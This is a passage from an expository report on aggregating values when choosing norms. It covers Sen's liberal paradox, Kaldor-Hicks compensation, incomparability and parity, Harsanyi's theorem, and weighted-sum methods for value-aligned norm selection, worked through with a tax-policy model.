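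The theorem applies to functions that rank every pair of options, so the value test can avoid the conflict by leaving some pairs unranked. If the list of values includes each person's well-being alongside fairness, no option can dominate one that everyone prefers to it, so the test leaves Fair and Unfair-II unranked. The conflict returns if the designer combines the scores into one number using a continuous formula that gives fairness some weight of its own.

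### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen had already found a conflict between unanimous preference and personal liberty. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from choices that society should leave to the individual, such as whether to sleep on your back or your belly. His condition of liberalism requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. Sen later summarised the theorem as showing that this condition cannot be combined with the Pareto principle and an unrestricted domain, which requires the method of social choice to work for any preferences people may have.

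Amartya Sen's best-known example has one copy of a risqué book and two people, a prude and an enthusiast. The prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that the enthusiast reads it. The enthusiast's first choice is that the prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Liberty lets each person decide whether to read the book himself, so "nobody reads it" is better than "the prude reads it", and "the enthusiast reads it" is better than "nobody reads it". But both people prefer "the prude reads it" to "the enthusiast reads it". Every option is therefore worse than one of the others.

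Continuity is not relevant here because none of the options varies by small amounts. Chang answers that the prude may agree to read the book to keep it from the enthusiast, which would waive his right. A defender of liberty could object that some rights should not be open to such bargains, but would then have to accept that the value of liberty can override what everybody wants.

### Compensation between people

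Few real policies leave nobody worse off. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a less demanding test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to pay. Feldman notes that the test is also called the potential Pareto improvement test, and that the imagined payments are in goods or money, not well-being.

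Wealth is the only good in the tax model, so the Kaldor-Hicks test compares total wealth. The common fund grows by 5% at every step, which makes the society richer in total under the equality set than under the baseline. The winners could therefore compensate the richest agents for everything they had lost, but much of the gain in equality would then disappear. The change passes the test even if no one is compensated, so passing doesn't imply the unanimous support that an actual Pareto improvement would have.

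The economist Tibor de Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can also contradict itself when there are two or more goods. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that Ann gets 2 points of satisfaction from each loaf of bread and 1 from each bottle of wine, while Bob gets 1 from each loaf and 2 from each bottle. Ann's points need not be comparable with Bob's. A bread policy produces three loaves and one bottle, and a wine policy produces one loaf and three bottles.

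| Policy | Ann has | Bob has | Ann's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread policy | 1 loaf | 2 loaves, 1 bottle | 2 | 4 |
| Wine policy | 1 loaf, 2 bottles | 1 bottle | 4 | 2 |
| Wine policy, after Ann gives Bob a bottle | 1 loaf, 1 bottle | 2 bottles | 3 | 4 |
| Bread policy, after Bob gives Ann a loaf | 2 loaves | 1 loaf, 1 bottle | 4 | 3 |

A move from the bread policy to the wine policy passes the test because Ann could then give Bob a bottle, which would return him to 4 points and leave her with 3 instead of 2. The move back also passes, because Bob could give Ann a loaf, which would return her to 4 points and leave him with 3 instead of 2. Each policy gives most of the goods to the person who cares less for what it mainly produces, so after a move in either direction, redistributing the new policy's output can make one person better off than before the move and the other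 no worse off.

*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes the legal scholar Richard Markovits, who concludes that the paradox invalidates the Kaldor-Hicks test. The University of Utah economists Glick and Lozada also describe the approach as full of logical inconsistencies. Scitovsky proposed requiring that a change pass the test and that the reverse change fail it. This removes the direct contradiction but, like the ordinary Pareto test, leaves the bread and wine policies unranked.

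### What could compensate a value?

A literal version of the Kaldor-Hicks test cannot show whether a large gain in equality compensates for a small loss of fairness. Under that test, a new rule set is an improvement if the designer could adjust it to restore the lost fairness and still keep some of the gain in equality. But a designer who may change all twelve numbers can turn any rule set into any other, so every new rule set passes if the old one is not Pareto-optimal, and none passes if it is. For example, the maximin set dominates the rule set from section 2 that scored 0.70 on both values. The designer can adjust the baseline into the maximin set, so even the baseline would count as an improvement on that rule set. If the old rule set is Pareto-optimal, no adjustment can succeed, because the result would dominate it.

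The more natural meaning is that the gain is worth the loss, which presupposes a rate of exchange between the two values. Moving from the fairness set to the maximin set raises equality by 0.14 and lowers fairness by 0.19, so the gain makes up for the loss only if a point of equality is worth at least 1.36 points of fairness. Moving to the product set instead raises equality by 0.11 and lowers fairness by 0.05, so a rate of 0.45 is enough (own arithmetic). Someone who values a point of each equally would accept the second move and reject the first.

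A designer could make such judgements one at a time, without a fixed rate for every case, but each judgement still implies a limit on the rate for that trade. Ann and Bob supply their own rates, because each knows how much wine would make up for a loaf of bread. Fairness has no preferences, so the people who make or live under the rules have to decide how much equality would make up for a loss of fairness.

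One way to obtain it is to ask people what they would give up for a fairer tax code. Kaplow and Shavell allow fairness to count in this way, as a taste people may have. If the honest people in the five-person society disliked seeing the evader get ahead of one of them, they might not prefer Q to P after all. But fairness would then matter only as much as people cared about it, and if they stopped caring, a rule's unfairness would no longer count against it.

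## If neither rule set dominates, are they equally good, incomparable or just unranked?

Until somebody decides how much equality makes up for a loss of fairness, dominance cannot rank the product set, which scores 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness, against the maximin set, which scores 0.74 on both. That is a fact about the test, and it leaves open how the two rule sets really compare. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses cases like this, in which each option is better in some respects and no overall verdict is obvious. (She is not the Howard Chang of Section 3.) There are five main answers:

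- The two rule sets are equally good.
- One of them is better because of a fact that the Pareto test does not use, such as the right rate of exchange between the values. Chang calls people who say this about hard cases epistemicists. They think there is an answer even if nobody can find it.
- They are incomparable. Neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them.
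- They are on a par, which is Chang's name for a fourth way of comparing, separate from better, worse and equally good.
- It is vague which is better, so "the product set is better" is neither true nor false. The philosopher John Broome is the best-known defender of this view.

These answers lead to different advice. If the rule sets are equally good, any small advantage should settle the choice. If one is better for a reason the Pareto test leaves out, the designer should look for that reason. If they are incomparable, some philosophers doubt that anything could justify choosing one over the other.

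### Why a missing ranking is not a tie

If the product set and the maximin set were equally good, any improvement to the product set, however small, would make it the better of the two. Suppose the designer raises the product set's scores to (0.72, 0.89). The improved version dominates the old one but not the maximin set, which still has 0.02 more equality. So two rule sets are not necessarily equally good just because neither dominates the other.

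Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, gives its general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

If two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. In Joseph Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two don't seem equally good.

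If "better" means "dominates", the premises are easy to establish, but they show only that dominance is an incomplete ranking. The argument can show that the values themselves are incomparable only if "better" means "better all things considered", and then the first and third premises need to be defended.

Anyone with a fixed rate of exchange between the two values will reject one of the argument's premises. Someone who weights the values equally thinks the product set is already better, since its average score is 0.795 and the maximin set's is 0.74. Someone who gives equality a weight of 14/17 and fairness 3/17 thinks the two sets are exactly equal, but then the improved product set is 0.01 ahead (own arithmetic). The argument can persuade only people who have weighed everything, still think neither set is better, and don't think an extra 0.01 on each value changes this. Many people feel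 this way about careers, but with tax codes the same feeling could just mean that nobody has yet thought hard enough about the exchange rate.

### Parity and vagueness

Someone can accept both premises without concluding that the rule sets are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues that incomparability would follow only if better, worse and equally good were the only ways two things can compare.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang's positive case starts by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that calling them equally creative seems wrong. But Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, running from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small difference in a single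 respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

The same argument works for rule sets. The product set dominates a rule set at (0.71, 0.74). Three increases of 0.01 in that rule set's equality turn it into the maximin set. After the first increase, neither set in the pair dominates the other, but it is hard to believe that 0.01 of equality could make two rule sets incomparable. If no increase does this, the product set and the maximin set are comparable. In that case, if neither is better and they are not equally good, they must be on a par.

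Small steps can connect almost any two rule sets in this way, so the principle could rule out incomparability altogether. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, suggests that Chang's argument may be circular. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that she meant the principle to hold only in a limited class of cases, which includes the comparison between Mozart and Michelangelo. A designer who wants to use it for tax codes would have to show that comparisons between them belong to this class too.

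Vagueness is a less exotic explanation. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs doesn't settle. "Better" could have them too, because its meaning doesn't fix an exact weight for each value. If the product set is better on some acceptable ways of making the word precise and the maximin set is better on others, neither set is definitely better, and adding 0.01 to each of the product set's scores might not change that. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

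Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose the designer improves the product set in tiny steps until it is definitely better than the maximin set. If the two start out incomparable, there is presumably no sharp point at which they stop being incomparable. There would then be a vague zone where it is false that the maximin set is better but not quite false that the product set is. Broome's "collapsing principle" is that if it is false that one option is better and not false that the other is, then the other is better. The product set would therefore be better throughout the vague zone, which would make the boundary sharp. Broome thinks the boundary is obviously vague, so he gives up incomparability. The principle is controversial, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who have published counterexamples.

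Ruth Chang admits that most writers on the subject favour some kind of indeterminacy. She objects that we can settle a vague question by decree, but not a hard comparison of values. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design doesn't settle whether it is. The same seems true of public decisions. If a finance ministry decreed that equality has a weight of 0.6, a citizen could still sensibly ask whether that was the right weight. A defender of vagueness would have to explain what the citizen is asking about.

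### Counting every unranked pair as a tie

A designer who wants a ranking without gaps can treat every unranked pair as a tie. Under this approach, which economists call the Pareto extension rule, x is at least as good as y unless y dominates x.

The rule ranks every pair, but a tie does not mean that two sets are equally good. The maximin set ties with the equality set, which scores 0.95 and -0.28. The equality set ties with the hypothetical rule set from Section 2 that scores 0.70 on both values (the 0.70 set). If tied sets were equally good, the maximin set and the 0.70 set would be equally good too, but the maximin set dominates the 0.70 set. The rule's strict preferences are transitive, which makes it quasi-transitive, but its ties are not.

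The rule is less arbitrary than it looks. Sen showed in 1970 that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of conditions. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved a matching result for the rule that ranks options by dominance and leaves the other pairs unranked. Both theorems concern people's preferences among at least three options. With values in place of people, they share these conditions:

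- The rule works however the values rank the options.
- It ranks an option above those it dominates, and counts two options as equal if every value does.
- How it ranks two options depends only on how each value ranks those two.
- It treats the values as interchangeable.

The results differ only in what they require of the final ranking. If the ranking must be complete and quasi-transitive, only the Pareto extension rule satisfies the conditions. If it must be fully transitive but may be incomplete, only the dominance ranking does.

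The proof relies on the condition that neither value may overrule the other. Suppose equality ranks three options in the order x, z, y, and fairness ranks them y, x, z. Both values favour x over z, so the rule must do the same. If it also ranked y above x, it would have to rank y above z, although only fairness favours y over z. Weymark uses a lemma showing that a value that can prevail alone in one such conflict can prevail in all of them. Fairness would then always override equality. But interchangeable values have the same power, so equality would also always override fairness, which is impossible. The rule therefore cannot rank y above x, and the same argument with the values swapped stops it from ranking x above y. So it must rank them as equal if completeness is required, or leave them unranked if full transitivity is required.

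This does not show that equality and fairness are incomparable, because the conditions exclude the information that could rank the two rule sets. Someone who thinks fairness matters more than equality rejects interchangeability, and someone who thinks 0.14 of fairness outweighs 0.03 of equality uses the sizes of the differences, which the conditions leave out.

### Choosing before the ranking is complete

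Weymark also points out that, when the individual rankings contain no ties, the same options are unbeaten whether we call the disputed pairs ties or leave them unranked. In that case, a designer who needs only an unbeaten option doesn't have to choose between the two treatments.

Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that it often is. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a maximal one, which no available option is better than. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option is optimal only if the ranking compares it with every other option. Ranked by dominance, the tax model's four optimised rule sets are all maximal and none is optimal. The Pareto extension rule would make all four optimal, but only by treating rule sets as equally good whenever neither dominates the other.

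One of Sen's reasons is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In the tax model, if the designer waits until the four sets are fully ranked, the baseline stays in force, and each of the four dominates it. Picking any of them is therefore better than waiting, even if the designer can't justify choosing it over the other three.

Other philosophers ask for more than Sen does. Under optimization, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as its rivals, so a choice between incomparable options can't be justified. Ruth Chang's comparativism also accepts a choice between options that are on a par, but not between incomparable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz answers that the reasons for an option are enough to justify choosing it, even if there are also reasons for the alternative. In public life, the dispute is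 about what the designer owes the people who wanted different rules. Under Sen's standard, the designer can tell them that no available rules were better, but not that the chosen rules are at least as good as the ones they wanted.

### Levi's stricter test

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that conflicts between values may remain unresolved, but he narrows the choice further. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he treats several ways of weighing the values as admissible and allows an option only if it is the best of all the available options under at least one of them.

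One simple way to apply this to the tax model is to give equality a weight between 0 and 1 and fairness the rest. If every weight is admissible, all four optimised sets pass, although the maximin set does so only when the weight on equality is between about 0.824 and 0.829. If the maximin set scored 0.73 on both values instead of 0.74, Sen would still allow the designer to choose it because it would be maximal, but Levi would not because no weighting would select it (own arithmetic). It would beat the product set under some weightings and the equality set under others, but never both under the same one.

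Levi's test is most useful when people agree roughly on the weights. If everyone accepts that equality should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the product set has the highest total throughout that range and is the only one of the four to pass (own arithmetic). The designer can then choose it without settling on an exact weight.

Replacing the weights with a range of totals for each rule set can hide the fact that one set is better on both values. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) criticises a model of this kind proposed by Joshua Gert, in which one item is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. With weights on equality from 0.4 to 0.6, the product set's totals run from 0.778 to 0.812, and those of the improved version at (0.72, 0.89) run from 0.788 to 0.822 (own arithmetic). The ranges overlap, so in this model the improved version does not rank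 above the original, even though it is better on both values. The mistake is to compare the two totals under different weights, since the improved version is 0.01 ahead under any single weight.

### How permitted changes can make the rules worse

Choosing a maximal option is safe when the designer can see all the options at once, but less safe when rules change one reform at a time and each proposal is compared only with the current rules.

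Suppose the maximin set is in force and a reformer proposes the equality set, which has more equality and less fairness. Neither dominates the other, so the change is permitted. Years later, people are angry about rich evaders, and another reformer proposes the 0.70 set, which gives up some equality to regain fairness. Again neither dominates, and the change is permitted. The society's rules are now worse on both values than those it started with.

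The society could also lose money. Since the maximin set dominates the 0.70 set, the society should be willing to pay something to return to the maximin set, and it could then repeat the same sequence. Philosophers discuss the same problem with careers, where a person moves from music to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and then pays to return to the original musical career.

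Nobody who kept to one exchange rate between equality and fairness would support both reforms. The first gives up 1.02 of fairness for 0.21 of equality, which is an improvement only if a point of equality is worth at least 4.9 points of fairness. The second gives up 0.25 of equality for 0.98 of fairness, so a point of equality must be worth at most 3.9 (own arithmetic). Levi's test blocks the sequence if the society uses the same weighting in every debate, but not if it may use any admissible weighting each time.

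One reply is that a designer who could foresee both debates would compare whole sequences of choices and see that keeping the maximin set is better than ending up with the 0.70 set. But governments seldom know which proposals will come next.

Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hsieh, is that constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing. A career succeeds only if a person stays with it for a while, and commitment can change what counts in its favour. Tax codes are somewhat similar, because people need stable rules to plan around. This is a reason not to change the rules every year, but it has little force against two reforms a generation apart.

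On Broome's view, someone who chooses law over music has also implicitly chosen law over any worse musical career, and should stick to that decision or openly repudiate it. A society that moved to the equality set would likewise have decided against the maximin set and, by implication, against anything the maximin set dominates. It could still adopt the 0.70 set later, but only by admitting that the first reform was a mistake. Broome finds it puzzling to endorse both decisions at the same time, though he doesn't think ending up worse off is irrational in itself.

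Admitting the mistake would suggest going back to the maximin set, which is a better remedy than adopting the 0.70 set. A simple procedure would make sure that somebody notices this. The society would keep every rule set that was once in force or on offer on the menu for later debates, as long as it is still feasible, and would reject any proposal that one of them dominates. The maximin set would then rule out the 0.70 set in the second debate. The drawback is that a society's options would depend on its history. Of two otherwise identical societies, one that had never considered the maximin set could move from the equality set to the 0.70 set, while one that had considered it could not.

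Ruth Chang, by contrast, thinks that hard cases rationally permit this kind of loss, which she calls "normative leakage". Part of the point of hard cases, in her view, is to let people change direction even if they lose something by it. She argues that such loss would be impermissible if these were cases of vagueness, and counts this as another reason to prefer parity. She also thinks that a person facing options on a par can commit to one and thereby create a reason to stick with it. This is easier to accept for one person choosing a career than for a legislature, where those who made the commitment may have left office before the next reform comes up.

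## When is it right to add the alignment scores?

A designer who wants a complete ranking of rule sets usually multiplies each alignment score by a weight, adds the results and picks the rule set with the highest total. This weighted sum is one aggregation rule, a formula that turns several alignment scores into a single number or ranking. In the tax model, the product set comes first if equality and fairness both have a weight of 1. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

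| Rule set | Sum of the two scores | Sum of their seventh powers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality set | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Fairness set | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Product set | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Maximin set | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| Baseline | -0.25 | -0.02 |

A weighted sum of the alignment scores makes any two rule sets comparable. If all the weights are positive, the rule set with the highest total is Pareto-optimal, because any rule set that dominated it would have a higher total.

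This isn't enough to justify adding the scores, because countless other formulas do the same. As Section 2 explained, any formula that rises whenever one score rises ranks a rule set above those it dominates. The last column of the table uses one such formula, which raises each score to the seventh power before adding. That shrinks middling scores far more than excellent ones, so rule sets that excel at one thing rank higher, and the equality set comes first. Both formulas rank all five rule sets and put the baseline last.

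### Trade-offs that do not depend on the other values

Additive value theory, a branch of decision theory, studies which preferences a sum can represent. Its main condition is that how someone would trade some values against each other never depends on how well the remaining values are served.

Here is a case where the condition fails. A legislature scores court systems from 0 to 1 on access (the share of people with a grievance who get a hearing), accuracy (the share of hearings that reach the right result) and thrift. A reform would raise access from 0.5 to 0.7 and lower thrift from 0.50 to 0.36. The courts would then put right 18 more grievances in every hundred if accuracy is 0.9, but 10 more if it is 0.5. If the legislature thinks the extra money is worth spending to put right 14 more grievances in every hundred, but no fewer, it should accept the reform when accuracy is 0.9 and reject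 it when accuracy is 0.5.

No sum can match both judgements. The reform changes the access term and the thrift term by the same amounts in both cases and leaves the accuracy term alone, so whatever the weights, the total either rises both times or falls both times. The sum fails because a hearing is worth more when the court gets the answer right, so the value of access depends on accuracy.

If there are at least three values that matter, the condition holds for all of them, and preferences change smoothly with the scores, then a sum can represent the preferences. With only two values the condition is too weak. Once the designer trades equality against fairness, no other value remains for the trade to depend on, so the condition requires only that more of each value is better whatever the level of the other. An extra requirement, called the Thomsen condition, fills the gap. Take a low, a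 middle and a high level of each value, and suppose that:

1. Low equality with middle fairness is exactly as good as middle equality with low fairness.
2. Middle equality with high fairness is exactly as good as high equality with middle fairness.

Then low equality with high fairness must be as good as high equality with low fairness. Any sum satisfies this condition, because if we write the two statements as equations and add them, the middle terms cancel and leave the third statement. For two values and smooth preferences, the converse also holds, so a sum can represent any preferences that always pass this test.

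But these results allow the designer to transform each alignment score before adding, as with the seventh powers. They even allow multiplication when all the scores are positive, because ranking by a product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms. Additive value theory therefore doesn't determine whether a designer should add two positive scores or multiply them.

Adding the scores as they stand requires a constant rate of exchange between values. This means that changing two options' scores by the same amounts never changes which option is better. Suppose the (equality, fairness) scores (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3) are equally good. If we add 0.1 to equality and subtract 0.2 from fairness in both, we get (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1), which must also be equally good. So 0.1 of equality is worth 0.2 of fairness, however much equality the society already has.

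The tax model gives some reason to doubt this. If average wealth is 50, the average gap in wealth between two people is 20 under the fairness set and 2.5 under the equality set (own arithmetic). Ending up in the poorest group is therefore a serious penalty under the fairness set but hardly one under the equality set. Someone who values fairness because they think evaders should be penalised would give up less equality for it when everyone is nearly equal. A fixed weight doesn't account for this, so it may rate the equality set too low.

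### Harsanyi's theorem, with values in place of people

The other main argument for adding comes from choice under risk. Utilitarians had long added up people's well-being without arguing for it. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular. By the 1950s, economists had largely given up adding well-being. Harsanyi opens *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by granting that the idea had not survived the Pareto school's criticism. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a function of whatever form fits one's own value judgements.

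Harsanyi's theorem shows that a few assumptions about risk take away most of that freedom. It concerns a fixed group of people, but nothing in the mathematics depends on their being people, so values can take their place. The options are now lotteries over rule sets. A government faces one, for instance, when it doesn't know which of two tax codes will survive a challenge in court. The assumptions become:

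- The overall ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory. In other words, the designer can give each rule set a number, its utility, so that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher average utility.
- Of two lotteries, the one with the higher average alignment score on a value is better for that value.
- The overall ranking respects Pareto. A lottery that is at least as good for every value is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for one value, it is better overall.

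The proof for two values is short.

1. If two lotteries have the same average equality and the same average fairness, each is at least as good as the other for both values. By Pareto, they are equally good overall. The average utility of a lottery therefore depends only on those two averages, e and f, and we can write it as W(e, f).
2. Let a fair coin decide between two lotteries. The average scores of the combined lottery lie halfway between those of the original two, and so does its average utility. Other odds work the same way.
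3. So W changes at a constant rate along any straight line from one pair of scores to another. Only functions of the form W = a × e + b × f + c do this.
4. Raising one average while keeping the other fixed makes a lottery better, again by Pareto, so a and b are positive. The constant c is the same for every lottery and doesn't affect the ranking.

Unlike additive value theory, this gives a sum of the scores themselves, because of the second assumption. Under that assumption, for example, a coin toss between equality scores of 0.4 and 0.8 is exactly as good for equality as a guaranteed score of 0.6.

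The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine them, since any positive a and b satisfy the assumptions. For example, one might choose between the equality set for certain and a coin toss between the product set and the baseline. The coin toss has an average equality of 0.525 and an average fairness of 0.145, which is 0.425 less equality and 0.425 more fairness than the equality set (own arithmetic). Someone who weights the values equally should be indifferent, while someone who prefers the equality set gives equality more weight. Both positions are consistent with the theorem.

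Harsanyi had a second argument about how to weigh people's interests, and it does lead towards equal weights. He asked what an observer would prefer if they had the same chance of being any member of society. Greaves explains that this was Harsanyi's model of an impartial point of view, which gives equal weight to each person's interests. The argument has no counterpart for values, because an observer has no chance of being a value such as equality or fairness. It also seems wrong to call someone partial for caring more about one value than another.

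### Adding before or after averaging

The Pareto assumption is stronger than it looks when it covers lotteries. Suppose one reform is equally likely to give a society scores of 0.8 on both equality and fairness or 0 on both. A second is equally likely to give it 0.8 on equality and 0 on fairness or the reverse. Both reforms average 0.4 on each value, so they are equally good under the assumption. Yet a designer who thinks equality is worth little in an unfair society would choose the first, while one who mostly wants to avoid scoring 0 on both values would choose the second.

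Greaves notes a similar doubt in the original debate. People who think equality of well-being matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries, because two lotteries can offer each person the same prospects even though one always leaves people equal and the other never does.

Adding the scores doesn't distinguish the two reforms. The total is 0.8 for both, whether the designer adds the scores in each outcome and then averages, or averages each score and then adds. The order does matter if the designer multiplies the scores instead.

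| | Average each score, then add | Add, then average | Average each score, then multiply | Multiply, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values succeed or fail together | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| One succeeds while the other fails | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |

Multiplying first rewards outcomes in which both values do well together. After averaging, that information is gone.

A rule set in the tax model is a lottery over final states, so the same issue arises there. Montes and Sierra multiply the two measures in the final state of each run and then average the results. For the product set this gives 0.66, while the product of its two alignment scores is 0.71 × 0.88, or 0.62. The first figure would be higher if runs with more equality also tended to have more fairness. Some of the gap may be luck, since their search kept the candidates with the highest estimates, and an estimate from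 500 runs can be a little too high.

Adding is convenient for the designer because it requires only the alignment scores. A designer with a published table of scores can compute the average sum but not the average product. This convenience is a reason to add only if the designer is indifferent between the two reforms.

### Is an alignment score the right thing to add?

In the best-known objection to Harsanyi's argument, Sen and Weymark accept the theorem but question what its terms mean. They argue that he has at most shown that overall good is a sum of people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers that represent each person's ranking of risky prospects. Suppose Ann thinks that an income of 40 for certain is exactly as good for her as a 50-50 chance of 10 or 90. Her utility at 40 is then, by definition, halfway between her utilities at 10 and 90.

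Her well-being at 40 might be less than halfway up, and a dislike of gambling might account for the difference. If well-being and utility can differ like this, a sum of utilities isn't a sum of well-being, and Harsanyi has not defended utilitarianism. His formula might even be compatible with prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

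Greaves describes this as the dominant view in the literature but thinks the dispute is about words. Everyone can agree that Ann is better off at 90 than at 40 and better off at 40 than at 10. The objection also assumes a definite fact, independent of risk, about how the two gaps compare. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before decision theory, did not refer to one precise scale. If so, Harsanyi was not confusing utility with some other definite quantity, and he could reasonably use the utility scale to make the term exact and then show that overall good is a sum on that scale.

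The tax model does have another definite quantity, the equality measure 1 - 2G, which Montes and Sierra wrote down before anybody considered how to rank lotteries. A designer might prefer a Gini index of 0.20 for certain to even chances of 0.10 and 0.30, although both have an average equality score of 0.60. If the designer's reason concerns only equality, the theorem's second assumption fails for them, because the average score doesn't decide which lottery is better for equality. Harsanyi's argument would still support adding, but the designer would have to add a different measure of equality, one that falls at an increasing rate as the Gini index rises.

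A version of Greaves's reply can be made here too. The idea of equality does not favour 1 - 2G over, say, the square-root formula in Section 2, so a designer could follow Harsanyi's example and adjust each measure until its average matches careful judgements about risky prospects before adding them. This would make the sum much easier to defend. The totals at the start of this section lack this defence because the published measures were never adjusted in this way.

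### A set of weightings instead of one

Expected utility theory, as Harsanyi used it, requires that the designer can compare any two lotteries. A designer who can't compare the product set with the maximin set doesn't meet this requirement. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to individuals and societies that leave some options unranked. The result is a set of aggregation rules, all utilitarian in a generalised sense, rather than a single rule.

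If each value still has one measure, this amounts to using a set of weightings. One rule set is at least as good as another when its total is at least as high under every weighting. If each has the higher total under some weighting, the pair stays unranked.

This ranks more pairs when the weightings are closer together. With weights on equality from 0.4 to 0.6, the product set comes first, as it did under Levi's test in Section 4. The fairness set and the maximin set both rank above the equality set, and the baseline comes last. Of the ten pairs, only the fairness and maximin sets remain unranked against each other, because the fairness set has the higher total when the weight on equality is below about 0.58 and the lower total above that (own arithmetic). If every possible weighting is included, the ranking reduces to dominance, which leaves six pairs unranked.

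This seems the most honest form of the argument for adding, because nobody has to invent exact weights.

### How one method of choosing norms adds up value support

People who build tools for choosing norms tend to take addition for granted. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) wrote the choice as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*. Each candidate norm has a variable that is 1 if the authority adopts it and 0 if not, and constraints exclude incompatible or redundant combinations. In their airport example, four combinations tie if the program simply adopts as many norms as it can. Each combines either free crossing or passport registration with an entry form for either locals or visitors.

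The 2018 version by Serramia and colleagues can use values to choose among such combinations. The authority states its preferences between values, and the program converts them into a number for each value. That number is a small random amount plus the numbers of the values immediately below it. To calculate a norm's support, the program multiplies the norm's rate for each value by that value's number and adds the results. The support of a rule set is the sum of the support of its norms. The program can combine this total with the cost of the norms and the number of proposals they represent, using three further weights that add up to 1.

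Suppose the authority prefers free movement to safety, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Free crossing has rates of 1 for free movement and -1 for safety, so it scores 0.5. Each form requirement has the opposite rates and scores -0.5. Free crossing alone should therefore have the most value support, but the published solution adds a form for locals or for visitors, which would reduce the total to 0. That solution would be correct if the program counted only the values a norm promotes and ignored those it demotes (own arithmetic). The discrepancy matters because the sum is supposed to settle whether harm to one value offsets support for another.

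The random amounts prevent ties, but if the authority leaves two values unranked, which one counts for more is random. A later paper, *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by requiring a complete ranking of the values, with ties allowed. If there are no ties, the lowest-ranked value gets 1, the next 2, the next 4 and so on, so that each number is one more than the sum of those below it.

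The 2023 paper also derives the support rates, which the earlier paper assumed. For each value, somebody judges how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, each on a scale from -1 to 1. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between the two judgements. A prohibition has the opposite effect, and a permission has a chosen fraction of the obligation's effect. The paper's example is a game in which agents walk between two points and find litter on the way.

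| Norm | Civility (counts 2) | Timeliness (counts 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in their way | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all litter they see | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | -1 | 1 | -1 |

Any two of the three norms are incompatible or redundant, so the authority can adopt only one. None of them dominates another, so the sum of the alignment scores is the only basis for choosing the first. That choice doesn't depend much on the ratio being 2, since by this report's own calculation any ratio between about 1.1 and 5 would give the same result.

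Serramia and colleagues then apply the method to the European Values Study, a large survey. They score norms that permit or prohibit divorce and adoption by homosexual couples on two values, religion and permissiveness. They judge an action by religion using the average answer of respondents who call religion important, and by permissiveness using the average answer of the rest. Each value's weight is its group's share of the population. In Sweden, where 31% call religion important, permitting adoption scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61, or 0.56. The method recommends permitting both divorce and adoption in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

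If you multiply each group's average by its share of the population and add the results, you get the average answer of the whole population. Apart from the effect of skipped questions, the total is the same whether or not you group people by religion or permissiveness. The sum is therefore easy to justify as a way of averaging opinions, but this gives little support to adding scores on two values that the same person holds.

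Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "inherently utilitarian" and that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. Serramia Amoros (2021) says the same about quantification in *Value-aligned norm selection* and develops an alternative that uses only rankings.

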